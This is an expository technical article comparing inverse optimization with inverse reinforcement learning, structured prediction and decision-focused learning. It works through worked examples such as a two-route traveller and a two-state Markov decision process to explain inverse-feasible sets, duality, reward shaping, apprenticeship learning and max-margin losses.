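# Inverse optimization compared with inverse reinforcement learning, structured prediction and decision-focused learning

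## Forward and inverse problems: what is observed and what is sought

Optimization normally starts with an objective and constraints and computes the best decision. Inverse optimization, a method from operations research, starts with decisions that people have already made and infers an objective under which those decisions are best, or close to best. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes uses that range from estimating travellers' route preferences to recovering the aims behind past medical treatments.

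Three branches of machine learning do something similar to inverse optimization. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that unfolds over many steps. Structured prediction learns a score whose maximum is a composite object, such as a path or a matching. Decision-focused learning trains a model to predict the costs in an optimization problem and evaluates it by the decisions its predictions lead to. These fields overlap, and Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies IRL as one application of inverse optimization. But researchers in these fields start from different data and have different goals, which explains a fair number of their disagreements.

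### A traveller with two routes

The forward problem is the optimization problem that the researcher supposes the decision maker solves. Its constraints are known and its objective is not. Take a traveller who minimizes

w × time + (1 − w) × toll,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that only the traveller knows. Route A has time 1 and toll 3. Route B has time 3 and toll 1. Route A therefore costs w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w, route B costs 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w, and A is optimal exactly when w is at least 0.5.

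The inverse problem is to infer something about w from the traveller's observed choice. Suppose the traveller takes A. Every w from 0.5 to 1 explains that choice perfectly, and the data give no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues call the set of all such parameters the inverse-feasible set. Observing this one choice halves the possible range of w but cannot narrow it further.

A second choice under different conditions can narrow the range of possible weights. If the toll on A rises to 5, its cost becomes 5 − 4w, and A is optimal only when w is at least 2/3. A traveller who switches to B must therefore have a weight between 1/2 and 2/3. Much of the recent literature uses data of this sort. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) consider an observer who sees a changing signal (here, the day's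 tolls) and the agent's response, knows which actions were open to the agent, and wants to predict responses to future signals.

In what Chan and colleagues call classical inverse optimization, the inferred objective must fit the observed decisions perfectly, and the analyst picks the parameter in the inverse-feasible set that is closest to a prior guess. With a prior guess of w = 0.3 and an observed trip on A, that rule returns w = 0.5, the nearest value that makes A optimal. At that value the traveller is indifferent between the routes, which suggests that closeness to the guess may be an odd criterion. Data-driven inverse optimization allows an imperfect fit and penalizes each decision that the objective fails to explain. With many observations this is usually the only option, because people err, measurements contain errors, and the true objective may lie outside the family that the analyst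 is searching.

A decision is a vector x, here (time, toll), so A is (1, 3) and B is (3, 1). The objective is a vector c, here (w, 1 − w), and the cost of a decision is c · x. The true objective is c\*, the learned one is ĉ, the observed decision is x, and x(c) is a decision that is best under c.

### Linear programs and their duals

A linear program minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. The route choice becomes a linear program if the traveller may split trips between the routes, taking A for a share p of trips and B for a share q. The traveller then minimizes (3 − 2w)p + (1 + 2w)q subject to p + q = 1, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

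Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which looks for the best lower bound on the first program's cost. In the example the dual is to make a number y as large as possible while keeping y ≤ 3 − 2w and y ≤ 1 + 2w. The largest such y is the cost of the cheaper route. In general, the program

minimize c · x subject to Mx ≥ b

has the dual

maximize b · λ subject to Mᵀλ = c and λ ≥ 0.

(An equality such as p + q = 1 counts as two inequalities.) For any x and λ that satisfy these constraints, c · x = λ · Mx ≥ λ · b, so the dual objective λ · b never exceeds the primal objective c · x. Strong duality is the theorem that the two are equal at the optimum. Complementary slackness expresses the same fact for each constraint, in that an entry of λ can be positive only where the matching constraint in Mx ≥ b holds with equality.

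In inverse problems, the dual provides a short proof of optimality. Showing directly that A is optimal means comparing it with every alternative, and a city road network may contain millions of routes. Duality replaces these comparisons with the single condition that some λ ≥ 0 satisfies Mᵀλ = c and c · x = b · λ. In the example, the traveller's use of A implies y = 3 − 2w, and the other constraint requires y ≤ 1 + 2w, so w ≥ 0.5, as before.

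The observed x is a constant in the inverse problem, so these conditions are linear in the unknowns c and λ. Ahuja and Orlin used this in 2001 to show that the inverse of a linear program can also be a linear program, provided the analyst measures distance from the prior guess by the sum of the absolute differences or by the largest of them. Problems with whole-number decisions have no such compact set of optimality conditions in general. Chan and colleagues explain that inverting these problems tends to require exponentially many constraints or an algorithm that adds constraints a few at a time.

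### Decisions in sequence

Many decisions come in sequences, where each one changes what is possible next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of moving to each next state after an action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. For a driver crossing a city, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, and the next state is uncertain because the road ahead may be clear or blocked. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The two-route problem is the smallest case, with one state, two actions and a reward equal to minus the cost.

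The value v(s) of a state is the best expected discounted reward obtainable from there, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) },

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. An MDP with finitely many states and actions can also be written as a linear program: find the smallest values v for which v(s) is at least the expression in braces for every state and action. A policy is optimal exactly when, at every state, the inequality for its chosen action is an equality. This is complementary slackness once more, and it gives the inverse-feasible set of rewards the same form as the set of route weights.

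The dual of this program has one variable for each state-action pair, and together these variables form the occupancy measure, which gives how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair. Total expected reward is the sum of each reward times its occupancy, so an MDP still has an objective of the form c · x.

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* defines IRL as estimating the reward function of an MDP from examples that a teacher provides. Chan and colleagues note in the electronic companion to their review that these examples can be either a full policy or a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. A full policy covers what the driver would do at every junction, while trajectories cover only what the driver did at the junctions reached. Early IRL methods used the full policy, but in practice researchers often have only trajectories.

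### Learning from other kinds of data

Structured prediction does not require a decision maker. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes it as a version of classification in which the output is a structured object, such as a sequence or a graph. For example, a program that labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on scores every possible labelling of the whole sentence and returns the highest-scoring one. Its training data are sentences with correct labellings. Choosing the labelling is mathematically a forward problem with an unknown objective, but the method does not assume that the writer of the sentence was maximizing anything.

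Elmachtoub and Grigas study decision-focused learning. Their typical user is a dispatcher who does not know today's travel times, predicts them from the hour and the weather, and sends vehicles along the routes with the shortest predicted times. The records contain past conditions and the travel times that followed. An ordinary regression is fitted to predict every travel time accurately. Elmachtoub and Grigas want predictions that lead to good routes, even if some are wrong for roads that no sensible route would use.

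Pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two outcomes and says which is better, are another source of data. In the two-route example, a comparison gives the same information as a choice. With a hundred routes, a choice gives more, because it implies that the chosen route is at least as good as each of the other ninety-nine, while a comparison ranks only two routes.

| Field | Data | Taken as known | Goal |
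|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse optimization | Decisions, often under changing conditions | The constraints on each decision | The decision maker's objective, or good predictions of later decisions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A policy, or trajectories of states and actions | States, actions and discount factor; usually the transition probabilities or a simulator | The reward function, or a policy that performs well under it |
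| Structured prediction | Inputs paired with correct outputs | The set of possible outputs | Correct outputs for new inputs |
| Decision-focused learning | Features paired with past cost vectors | The constraints | Decisions with low true cost |
| Learning from comparisons | Judgements of which of two outcomes is better | A model of how preferences produce judgements | An objective that ranks new outcomes correctly |

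Only decision-focused learning has the true objective in its training data. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025) explain in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* that its methods do not carry over directly to inverse optimization because they need past objective functions, which are unavailable there. A dispatcher can look up what last Tuesday's route cost and what the best route would have cost, but an analyst watching the traveller cannot, because both costs depend on the unobserved w.

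Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2020), in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, point out that a learner can drive the usual losses towards zero without its estimates approaching the true parameters, and they regard exact recovery as too ambitious a target in general. Whether failing to recover the parameters is a defect depends on what the estimate is for. The traveller takes route A today under a weight of either 0.6 or 0.8, so both estimates are equally good for forecasting tomorrow's identical trip. But their predictions differ after the toll on A rises to 5, when a weight of 0.6 predicts B and 0.8 still predicts A.

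### What no amount of choice data can settle

Suppose the traveller's weights on time and toll were 8 and 2 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Every route's weighted total would be ten times as large, but the ranking of routes would be the same. Multiplying an objective by a positive number does not change any decision, so observed choices, however many, cannot determine its scale. Chan and colleagues call this property scaling invariance. The usual remedy is to fix the scale by convention, as the example does with the weights w and 1 − w, which add up to one.

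Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues state the limit more broadly, noting that any strictly increasing transformation of an objective preserves its minimizers. At best, an observer can therefore learn which decisions the agent considers optimal in each situation. The observer cannot identify the objective itself without first restricting the candidates, for instance to weighted sums of time and toll.

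### Suboptimality loss and regret

A learned objective may fail to explain what the decision maker did, or it may lead to recommendations the decision maker would not want, and these two failures are easy to confuse.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduced the suboptimality loss, which measures how poorly the learned objective explains the observed decision. It is the objective value of the observed decision minus the minimum value, both computed with the learned objective: ĉ · x − ĉ · x(ĉ). Regret is how much the recommended decision's value exceeds the minimum under the true objective: c\* · x(ĉ) − c\* · x(c\*). Elmachtoub and Grigas call regret the SPO loss, after the initials of their paper's title.

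Let the true weight be 0.8, so that A truly costs 1.4 and B truly costs 2.6, and let the traveller take A. Four candidate values of the learned weight then give:

| Learned weight | Recommended route | Suboptimality loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.49 | B | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | A | 0 | 0 |

As the learned weight rises from 0 to 0.49, the suboptimality loss falls almost to zero, but the recommendation does not improve. Conversely, if the true weight is 0.51 and the learned weight is 0, the suboptimality loss is 2 but the regret is only 0.04, because this traveller is nearly indifferent between the routes. A small value of one quantity therefore does not by itself guarantee a small value of the other. In early 2025, *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) listed it as unknown whether fitting noisy data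 by suboptimality loss limits the error in decisions.

People minimize the suboptimality loss partly because it can be computed without c\*. It is also convex when the objective is linear in its parameters, so standard algorithms can find its minimum. Regret, by contrast, jumps from 1.20 to 0 as the learned weight passes 0.5 and is flat on either side, so an algorithm cannot tell from a small change in the weight which way to move it. However, the suboptimality loss depends on scale. Shrinking the learned weights from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.03, 0.07) reduces the loss from 0.80 to 0.08 without changing the recommended route or the regret. Shrinking them all the way to zero gives the zero objective, which fits any data.

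The two quantities do meet in a sum. Sakaue and colleagues work with the estimate loss, c\* · x(ĉ) − c\* · x, which equals regret whenever the observed decision is truly optimal. (If the traveller blunders onto B, the estimate loss of a good recommendation is negative, while its regret is zero.) Adding the suboptimality loss to it gives

(ĉ − c\*) · (x − x(ĉ)).

For a learned weight of 0.3 the sum is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. The second factor is the difference between what the traveller did and what the learned objective recommended, and the analyst can see both. The 2017 algorithm of Bärmann and colleagues corrects the weights after each trip using only this difference. If the traveller always chooses optimally, the average of the sum tends to zero over many trips, and so does the average regret, even though nobody can compute the regret of a single trip. Papers in this line of work also use "regret"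 in the online-learning sense, meaning a learner's accumulated loss minus that of the best fixed parameter in hindsight. Here the word always refers to the cost of a recommended decision.

Researchers have proposed four main ways to infer w from one observed trip on route A. The first is to report the whole interval from 0.5 to 1, since every value in it is consistent with the trip. An analyst who needs a single number can choose the weight that gives A the largest advantage over its rival, or can assume that lower-cost routes are only more likely to be chosen and pick the weight that makes the observed trip most probable. An analyst who wants w only to recommend routes doesn't need its exact value and can judge an estimate by what the recommended trips cost the traveller.

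## Describing every objective that explains the decisions

The traveller's trip on route A fits every weight from 0.5 to 1 equally well, so narrowing that range requires an assumption other than optimality. This is the basic argument for reporting the whole inverse-feasible set instead of a single objective.

Keeping the whole set also lets the analyst see which forecasts the data support. If the toll on A falls to 2, A is optimal for every w above 1/3, and the analyst can forecast A without knowing more about w. If the toll rises to 5, different weights in the interval make different routes optimal, and an analyst who had settled on one weight would forecast a route with no evidence for the choice. New data cannot exclude the true weight as long as the traveller chooses optimally, because the true weight then belongs to each trip's set and so to their intersection.

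Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, take a similar position on the continuous-time version of the problem. They want to characterize all the solutions, and they object that earlier methods searched for the cost within overly restrictive classes of functions.

### The set for a linear program

Suppose the decision maker minimizes c · x subject to Mx ≥ b, and the analyst observes x. Chan and colleagues describe the inverse-feasible set as all vectors c for which some λ satisfies

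Mᵀλ = c, λ ≥ 0 and λ · (Mx − b) = 0.

The first two conditions are dual feasibility and the last is complementary slackness. Dual feasibility makes λ · b a lower bound on the cost of every feasible decision, and complementary slackness means x reaches this bound, so x is optimal. Conversely, if x is optimal, such a λ exists by strong duality.

Under these conditions, an entry of λ can be positive only where a constraint holds with equality at x, so c must be a non-negative combination of the corresponding rows of M. Each of these rows is perpendicular to a wall of the feasible region that x touches. A decision at a corner touches several walls, so a wide range of objectives explains it. A decision in the middle of a wall is explained only by the zero objective and one other objective, up to scale. A decision in the interior touches no wall, so only the zero objective explains it.

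In the two-route problem, a traveller who uses A for every trip has p = 1 and q = 0. The constraints that hold with equality are p + q = 1 and q ≥ 0, and combining them gives cost vectors of the form (y, y + λ) with λ ≥ 0. As expected, these are exactly the cost pairs in which A costs no more than B.

Ahuja and Orlin looked only for the cost vector in this set closest to a given one, but the constraints of their program describe the whole set.

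### The same derivation for a Markov decision process

The derivation carries over to an MDP once the policy is represented by its occupancy measure. Let d(s, a) be the entry for action a in state s, and let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s. The forward problem is then

maximize Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

subject to Σₐ d(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′, and d ≥ 0.

The equalities are flow constraints. For a driver, they mean that the discounted visits to a junction equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other junctions. Every solution of the constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that this policy takes action a there. Nothing is lost, therefore, by optimizing over d. (Some papers multiply d by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to one.)

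The dual has one variable v(s) for each flow constraint, and its constraints are the value-function inequalities from the previous section. IRL papers use the word "expert" for the decision maker whose behaviour they take to be optimal. An expert with occupancy measure dᴱ is optimal under r exactly when some v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a,

with equality wherever dᴱ(s, a) is positive. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, derive the set in this way, using costs in place of rewards.

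Rearranging the inequality gives a recipe for constructing every member of the set. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and choose a penalty g(s, a) ≥ 0 that is zero for every pair the expert visits. Then the reward

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − g(s, a)

makes the expert optimal. The recipe shows how little a complete policy can settle. Imagine a city with 100 junctions and four possible turns at each, and an expert who reaches every junction and always makes the same turn there. There are 400 unknown rewards, and the recipe has 400 free numbers: 100 values and 300 penalties. Observing this expert forever produces 300 inequalities and not a single equation.

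Ng and Russell's optimality conditions, published in 2000, are a special case. They considered an expert who takes the same action, a₁, in every state, and a reward that depends only on the state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁ and Pₐ the matrix under another action a. The equalities give v = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r. Substituting this into the inequality for action a cancels the immediate reward on both sides and leaves

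(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a,

which is their condition. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, also note that their own, more general set reduces to linear programs of this kind. The one difference is that Ng and Russell require the expert's action to be optimal in every state, while the occupancy version ignores states that the expert never reaches. The two agree if the process can start in any state, as Junca and Leiva assume.

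Erkin and others, working in operations research, derived the same set in 2010. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the inverse problem of Erkin and others is to find the reward closest to a prior guess, with v kept as an explicit unknown. If the reward depends only on the state, eliminating v gives Ng and Russell's condition again.

Pauwels and colleagues use the same reasoning in continuous time and note that the value function is an auxiliary unknown in both the forward and inverse problems.

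The set also has a description that does not mention v. Total reward is linear in d, so the expert is optimal exactly when

r · (dᴱ − d) ≥ 0 for every occupancy measure d.

The occupancy measures form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, and the vectors r that satisfy this condition form its normal cone at dᴱ. If the expert never randomizes, dᴱ is a corner of the polytope, where the cone is widest.

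### A two-state example

In an example MDP with discount factor 0.5, the agent starts in state 1, where it can stay or go to state 2, which it can never leave. The expert goes to state 2 immediately. The unknown rewards are r(stay), r(go) and r(2), the reward for each period spent in state 2.

State 2 is worth r(2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2r(2). Going at once therefore earns r(go) + 0.5 × 2r(2) = r(go) + r(2), while staying forever earns 2r(stay). So going is optimal exactly when

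r(go) + r(2) ≥ 2r(stay).

The occupancy measures give the same inequality as above. The flow constraints are d(stay) + d(go) = 1 + 0.5 d(stay) for state 1 and d(2) = 0.5 d(go) + 0.5 d(2) for state 2. These two equations in three nonnegative unknowns define a line segment. Its ends, written as (d(stay), d(go), d(2)), are (0, 1, 1) for going at once and (2, 0, 0) for staying forever. The occupancy measures of all other policies lie between them. The normal cone at (0, 1, 1) consists of the rewards r with r · (−2, 1, 1) ≥ 0.

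Half of all possible reward vectors satisfy it, and they describe very different agents:

| r(stay) | r(go) | r(2) | Going at once earns | Staying forever earns | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Values the destination |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Values the move itself |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Dislikes waiting |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

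### Why shaping cannot change behaviour

The agent who values the destination and the agent who values the move have a closer connection than the table suggests. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, which assigns a number φ(s) to each state and adds

γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for taking action a in state s. In the example, choose φ(1) = 0 and φ(2) = 2. This adds 0 to r(stay), adds 1 to r(go) and subtracts 1 from r(2), so it turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0).

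The flow constraints explain why shaping never changes which policy is best. Multiply the constraint for each state by that state's φ and add the results. After rearrangement, the sum is

Σ d(s, a) [γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)] = −Σ μ(s) φ(s).

The left side is the total that shaping adds to a policy's return. The right side does not contain d, so this total is the same for every policy. The shaping terms are exactly the linear combinations of the flow constraints' coefficients, and the recipe for the inverse-feasible set already includes them. Setting φ = −v shows that every reward in the set is a shaping term minus penalties on the actions the expert avoids.

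Kamoutsi and colleagues also conclude that, for continuous states and actions, adding a shaping term to a member of the set gives another member. They note that every constant cost, including zero, belongs to the set. A constant reward k is a shaping term with φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state.

Shaping also makes it possible to count the quantities that can be inferred from behaviour. The two-state example has three unknown rewards, and shaping can change them in two independent ways, so behaviour depends on only one quantity, r(go) + r(2) − 2r(stay). Seeing the expert choose "go" shows only that this quantity is not negative.

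However, the equivalence depends on the transitions. Suppose a road opens from state 2 back to state 1, and using it earns nothing. An agent with rewards (0, 0, 1) stays in state 2, but one with rewards (0, 1, 0) returns to state 1 to repeat the move. An observer could not have distinguished the two agents with any amount of data from the original problem.

### Apprenticeship learning as a relaxation

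Apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng introduced in 2004, looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert without identifying the true reward. The analyst specifies a class R of possible rewards and solves

minimize over d the maximum over r in R of r · (dᴱ − d).

The inner maximum is the largest amount by which the policy could fall short of the expert. If the solution has value β and the true reward is in R, the learned policy earns at most β less than the expert.

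This looks like a different problem from describing the inverse-feasible set, but the dual connects them. In 2021 Kamoutsi and others took R to be all weighted averages of some known reward vectors and derived the dual problem. Written with rewards, it is

minimize over r and v the quantity Σ μ(s) v(s) − r · dᴱ

subject to the value-function inequalities. For any fixed r the best v is the optimal value function, so the objective is the best possible return minus the expert's return, both under r. In other words, it is the suboptimality loss. Junca and Leiva prove that if the expert is optimal for some reward in R, the rewards that solve this problem are exactly the inverse-feasible set, and they extend the result from weighted averages to any convex class. Apprenticeship learning in this form therefore returns an arbitrary member of the set, while inverse optimization adds a criterion for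 choosing one.

If we assume that the expert is exactly optimal, a small lapse can rule out every reasonable explanation of its decisions. Suppose the expert in the two-state example stays with probability 0.1 at each decision. The occupancy measure moves from the end of the segment to (2/19, 18/19, 18/19), a point inside it. The inequality for the rewards then becomes an equality, so the only rewards that remain are those that make staying and going equally good.

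Junca and Leiva respond by turning the equality conditions into a penalty. With r₀ as the prior guess, they solve

minimize α‖r − r₀‖² + Σ μ(s) v(s) − r · dᴱ

subject to the same inequalities. The number α sets how much the prior guess counts against the demonstrations, and α = 0 gives back the 2021 problem. The multipliers on the inequalities form the occupancy measure of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, so one computation yields both a reward and a policy.

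The stated reason for the change is that no cost can satisfy the exact conditions when the expert is suboptimal. This claim is too strong, because the class that the algorithm searches contains the zero cost, which makes every policy optimal. The practical problem, as in the example, is that the exact conditions keep only useless objectives.

### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

A tolerance can keep the set useful without a prior guess. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes several demonstrators and, for each demonstrator k, a known upper bound εₖ on how far k falls short of the best policy under the true reward. A reward stays in the set if every demonstrator k is within εₖ of the best policy under that reward. These conditions are still linear in r and v, and all the demonstrators share one value function.

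Even a poor demonstrator can help narrow the range of possible objectives. Let D be r(go) + r(2) − 2r(stay), the advantage of going at once in the two-state example. If the hesitant expert has a tolerance of 0.05, D must lie between about −0.05 and 0.95, because with a larger D the expert's shortfall would exceed 0.05. Suppose a second demonstrator never leaves state 1, and the analyst knows that this person's shortfall is at most 0.5. This behaviour is as bad as possible if D is positive, yet it reduces the upper limit on D from 0.95 to 0.5.

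An additional demonstrator can never enlarge the set, since the new set is the intersection of the old set with another. Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which it strictly shrinks. They require rewards to be non-negative, and they scale both rewards and occupancy measures to add up to one. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α now be the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy that falls outside those pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's tolerance is below α/Z.

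One reward shows why. It is 1/Z on every pair already visited and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it was in the set. The new demonstrator falls short of the optimum by α/Z, which exceeds the tolerance, so the reward is removed from the set. The condition can be demanding. With 200 visited pairs and 30 per cent of the new occupancy outside them, the tolerance must be below 0.0015, although rewards on this scale are also very small.

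Shrinking the set is useful only if it approaches the right set. Let d\* be the occupancy measure of the true optimal policy, which nobody observes. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the largest suboptimality of d\* under any reward still in the set, and bound it in two ways. Both bounds assume the stated tolerances do not exclude the target rewards.

One bound applies when the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal. If some weighted average of their occupancy measures has total absolute distance η from d\*, the error is at most η plus the average of their tolerances under the same weights.

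The other bound holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Consider a wrong reward r̃ under which d\* is more than δ below the best policy. Suppose that under some reward r′, d\* is optimal and a demonstrator k has a shortfall within δ of the stated limit εₖ. Suppose also that d\* leads k by more under r̃ than under r′. Then k's shortfall under r̃ is the shortfall of d\*, which exceeds δ, plus the lead of d\* over k, which exceeds εₖ − δ. The total exceeds εₖ, so the data exclude r̃. If every such r̃ has a matching r′ and k, the error is at most δ.

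This result is impressive because it uses demonstrations from people who are all far from optimal to recover what an optimal demonstrator would have revealed. But it needs nearly exact tolerances, because a generous tolerance excludes very little and one that is too small can exclude the true objective. The condition also refers to d\*, so an analyst cannot check it from the demonstrations. When the tolerances are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with mild values and gradually tightening them.

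They tested the method in a grid world of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that transport the agent to another square. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 random maps. In one series, demonstrator k knew how to use the first k portals, so later demonstrators were better and the twentieth was optimal. In the other series, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest.

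| Demonstrators | Suboptimality of the optimal policy under the learned reward, with 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 |

The second row is more interesting because no individual demonstrator improved, and a maximum-entropy baseline hardly gained from the additional data. The score measures how well the learned reward explains optimal behaviour, but a constant reward would achieve a perfect score of zero. The low scores are meaningful only because Kim and colleagues picked the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, which rules out constant rewards. The experiment therefore tests the set and the selection rule together.

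### What the set leaves undecided and what it costs

The full set of rewards that explain the decisions includes the zero reward unless the analyst excludes it. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so the full set gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. It cannot support even the cautious forecasts at the start of this section, where every weight in the interval predicted route A. Those forecasts worked because the weights w and 1 − w add up to one, a convention that excludes the zero objective. Optimality alone may not justify a more specific conclusion than the set, but an analyst has to assume a little more than optimality to use the set.

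The other objection is that learning the set can require too many samples. An analyst who already knows the transition probabilities and the expert's policy can describe the set with a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. Estimating those inputs is much harder. Junca and Leiva summarize work by Metelli, Lazzati and others, who let the learner query a simulator for both the transitions and the expert's choices. Even with this access, the number of samples needed grows so quickly with the number of states that learning the set becomes infeasible in large problems.

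The inequalities suggest why. There is one for every state-action pair, and each involves the probabilities of what happens after the action. Demonstrations contain no direct evidence about these probabilities for actions the expert never takes. For example, a driver's past trips contain no data about traffic on roads the driver always avoids, but whether avoiding them was optimal depends on that traffic.

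Continuous problems are harder. In Kamoutsi and colleagues' method, the number of sampled state-action pairs grows exponentially with the combined dimension of the states and actions. With six dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of samples needed by about 64. Long horizons add to the difficulty. If a cost violates the optimality conditions by at most ε, the expert can be suboptimal under it by up to ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 3ε when the discount factor γ is 0.5 and 101ε when it is 0.99. In their experiments on a control problem with one state variable and one action variable, the method needed far fewer samples than the theory required, but a two-dimensional test is weak evidence about how it would perform in ten dimensions.

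Whether estimating the set is worth the effort depends on what the analyst wants. Someone who only needs a policy as good as the expert's can use apprenticeship learning without estimating the set. Someone who wants to know what the expert values can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as the route example does with time and toll. The set then has one dimension per feature instead of one per state-action pair. Junca and Leiva caution that finding suitable features is itself difficult. The route example leaves out scenery, so a traveller who takes A for the scenery will appear to be taking it to save time.

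## Choosing the objective that separates the observed decision from the alternatives

Some objectives only barely explain the observed decision. The traveller's trip on route A fits w = 0.5, but at that weight the two routes are equally good. If the analyst recorded a toll of 3 and the true toll was 3.1, B was the better route at w = 0.5, and that weight no longer explains the trip. With a somewhat larger weight, A would still be better despite the error. This is why it helps to choose, among the objectives that explain the data, one that makes the observed decision better than the alternatives by a clear margin.

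With only one observed trip, this rule gives an extreme weight. A's advantage over B is 4w − 2, which is largest at w = 1, where the traveller ignores tolls altogether. The rule works better when the traveller has been observed choosing each route. Suppose the traveller also takes B on a day when the toll on A is 5. B's advantage that day is 4 − 6w, and the smaller of the two advantages is largest when 4w − 2 = 4 − 6w, at w = 0.6. A traveller with this weight switches routes when the toll on A is 4, halfway between the two observed tolls.

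### From margins to a loss

A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, 2003) extended this idea from single labels to structured outputs. Tsochantaridis and colleagues independently developed a similar method, the structured support vector machine. Both formulations use scores to be maximized, but the derivation is the same for costs to be minimized.

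Let xᵢ be the observed decision in example i. The method looks for a cost vector c that satisfies

c · x′ − c · xᵢ ≥ Δ(xᵢ, x′) for every feasible alternative x′,

where Δ is the required margin, which is zero when x′ = xᵢ and positive otherwise. Doubling c doubles every advantage, so any c that wins at all could meet the requirement by growing. The method therefore takes the shortest c that meets it, which amounts to fixing the length of c and making the margin as large as possible.

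With noisy data there may be no such c. The remedy is to allow each example a shortfall βᵢ and charge for it:

minimize (κ/2)‖c‖² + (1/N) Σ βᵢ

subject to c · x′ − c · xᵢ ≥ Δ(xᵢ, x′) − βᵢ for every i and x′.

The number κ sets how much a short c is worth relative to small shortfalls. Minimization pushes each βᵢ down to the lowest value that the constraints permit, which is

βᵢ = max over x′ of { c · xᵢ − c · x′ + Δ(xᵢ, x′) }.

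This is the structured hinge loss. Without Δ, it is the suboptimality loss. For the trip on A with a required margin of 1, it equals 3 − 4w until w reaches 0.75 and zero after that. Adding the margin raises the loss at w = 0.49 from 0.04 to 1.04, and the loss of the zero objective from 0 to 1.

The loss also limits the prediction error. The recommended decision x(c) is one of the alternatives in the maximum, and c · xᵢ − c · x(c) cannot be negative, so βᵢ is at least Δ(xᵢ, x(c)). Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, warn that this bound is usually far from tight and that minimizing the loss may not minimize the error itself. (Decision-focused learning has a hinge-like bound of its own, the SPO+ loss, which bounds regret.)

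### Why the required margin grows with the difference

Suppose a program labels the 20 words of a sentence, and compare a labelling that has one error with a labelling that has 20. A fixed margin would require the correct labelling to have a better objective value than both by the same amount. The labelling with one error shares 19 labels with the correct one, so their objective values differ in only a few terms, and the differences in those terms would have to be large. The labelling with 20 errors would meet the same requirement almost automatically and could still have an objective value close to that of the correct one. If Δ counts the wrong labels instead, the required margin is 1 for the first labelling and 20 for the second.

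### Replacing the alternatives by a dual

The constraints above include one for every alternative, and a sentence or a road network has far too many to list. For each example they amount to a single condition on the most threatening alternative:

c · xᵢ + max over x′ of { Δ(xᵢ, x′) − c · x′ } ≤ βᵢ.

Suppose the alternatives satisfy Mx′ ≥ b and the required margin is linear, Δ(xᵢ, x′) = k + ℓ · x′. Finding the most threatening alternative then means minimizing (c − ℓ) · x′, which is a linear program. By strong duality, the condition holds exactly when some dual vector λ satisfies

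Mᵀλ = c − ℓ, λ ≥ 0 and c · xᵢ + k − b · λ ≤ βᵢ.

The constraints are linear in c, λ and βᵢ, so training becomes one quadratic program of moderate size. When Δ and βᵢ are zero, the constraints define the inverse-feasible set of a linear program.

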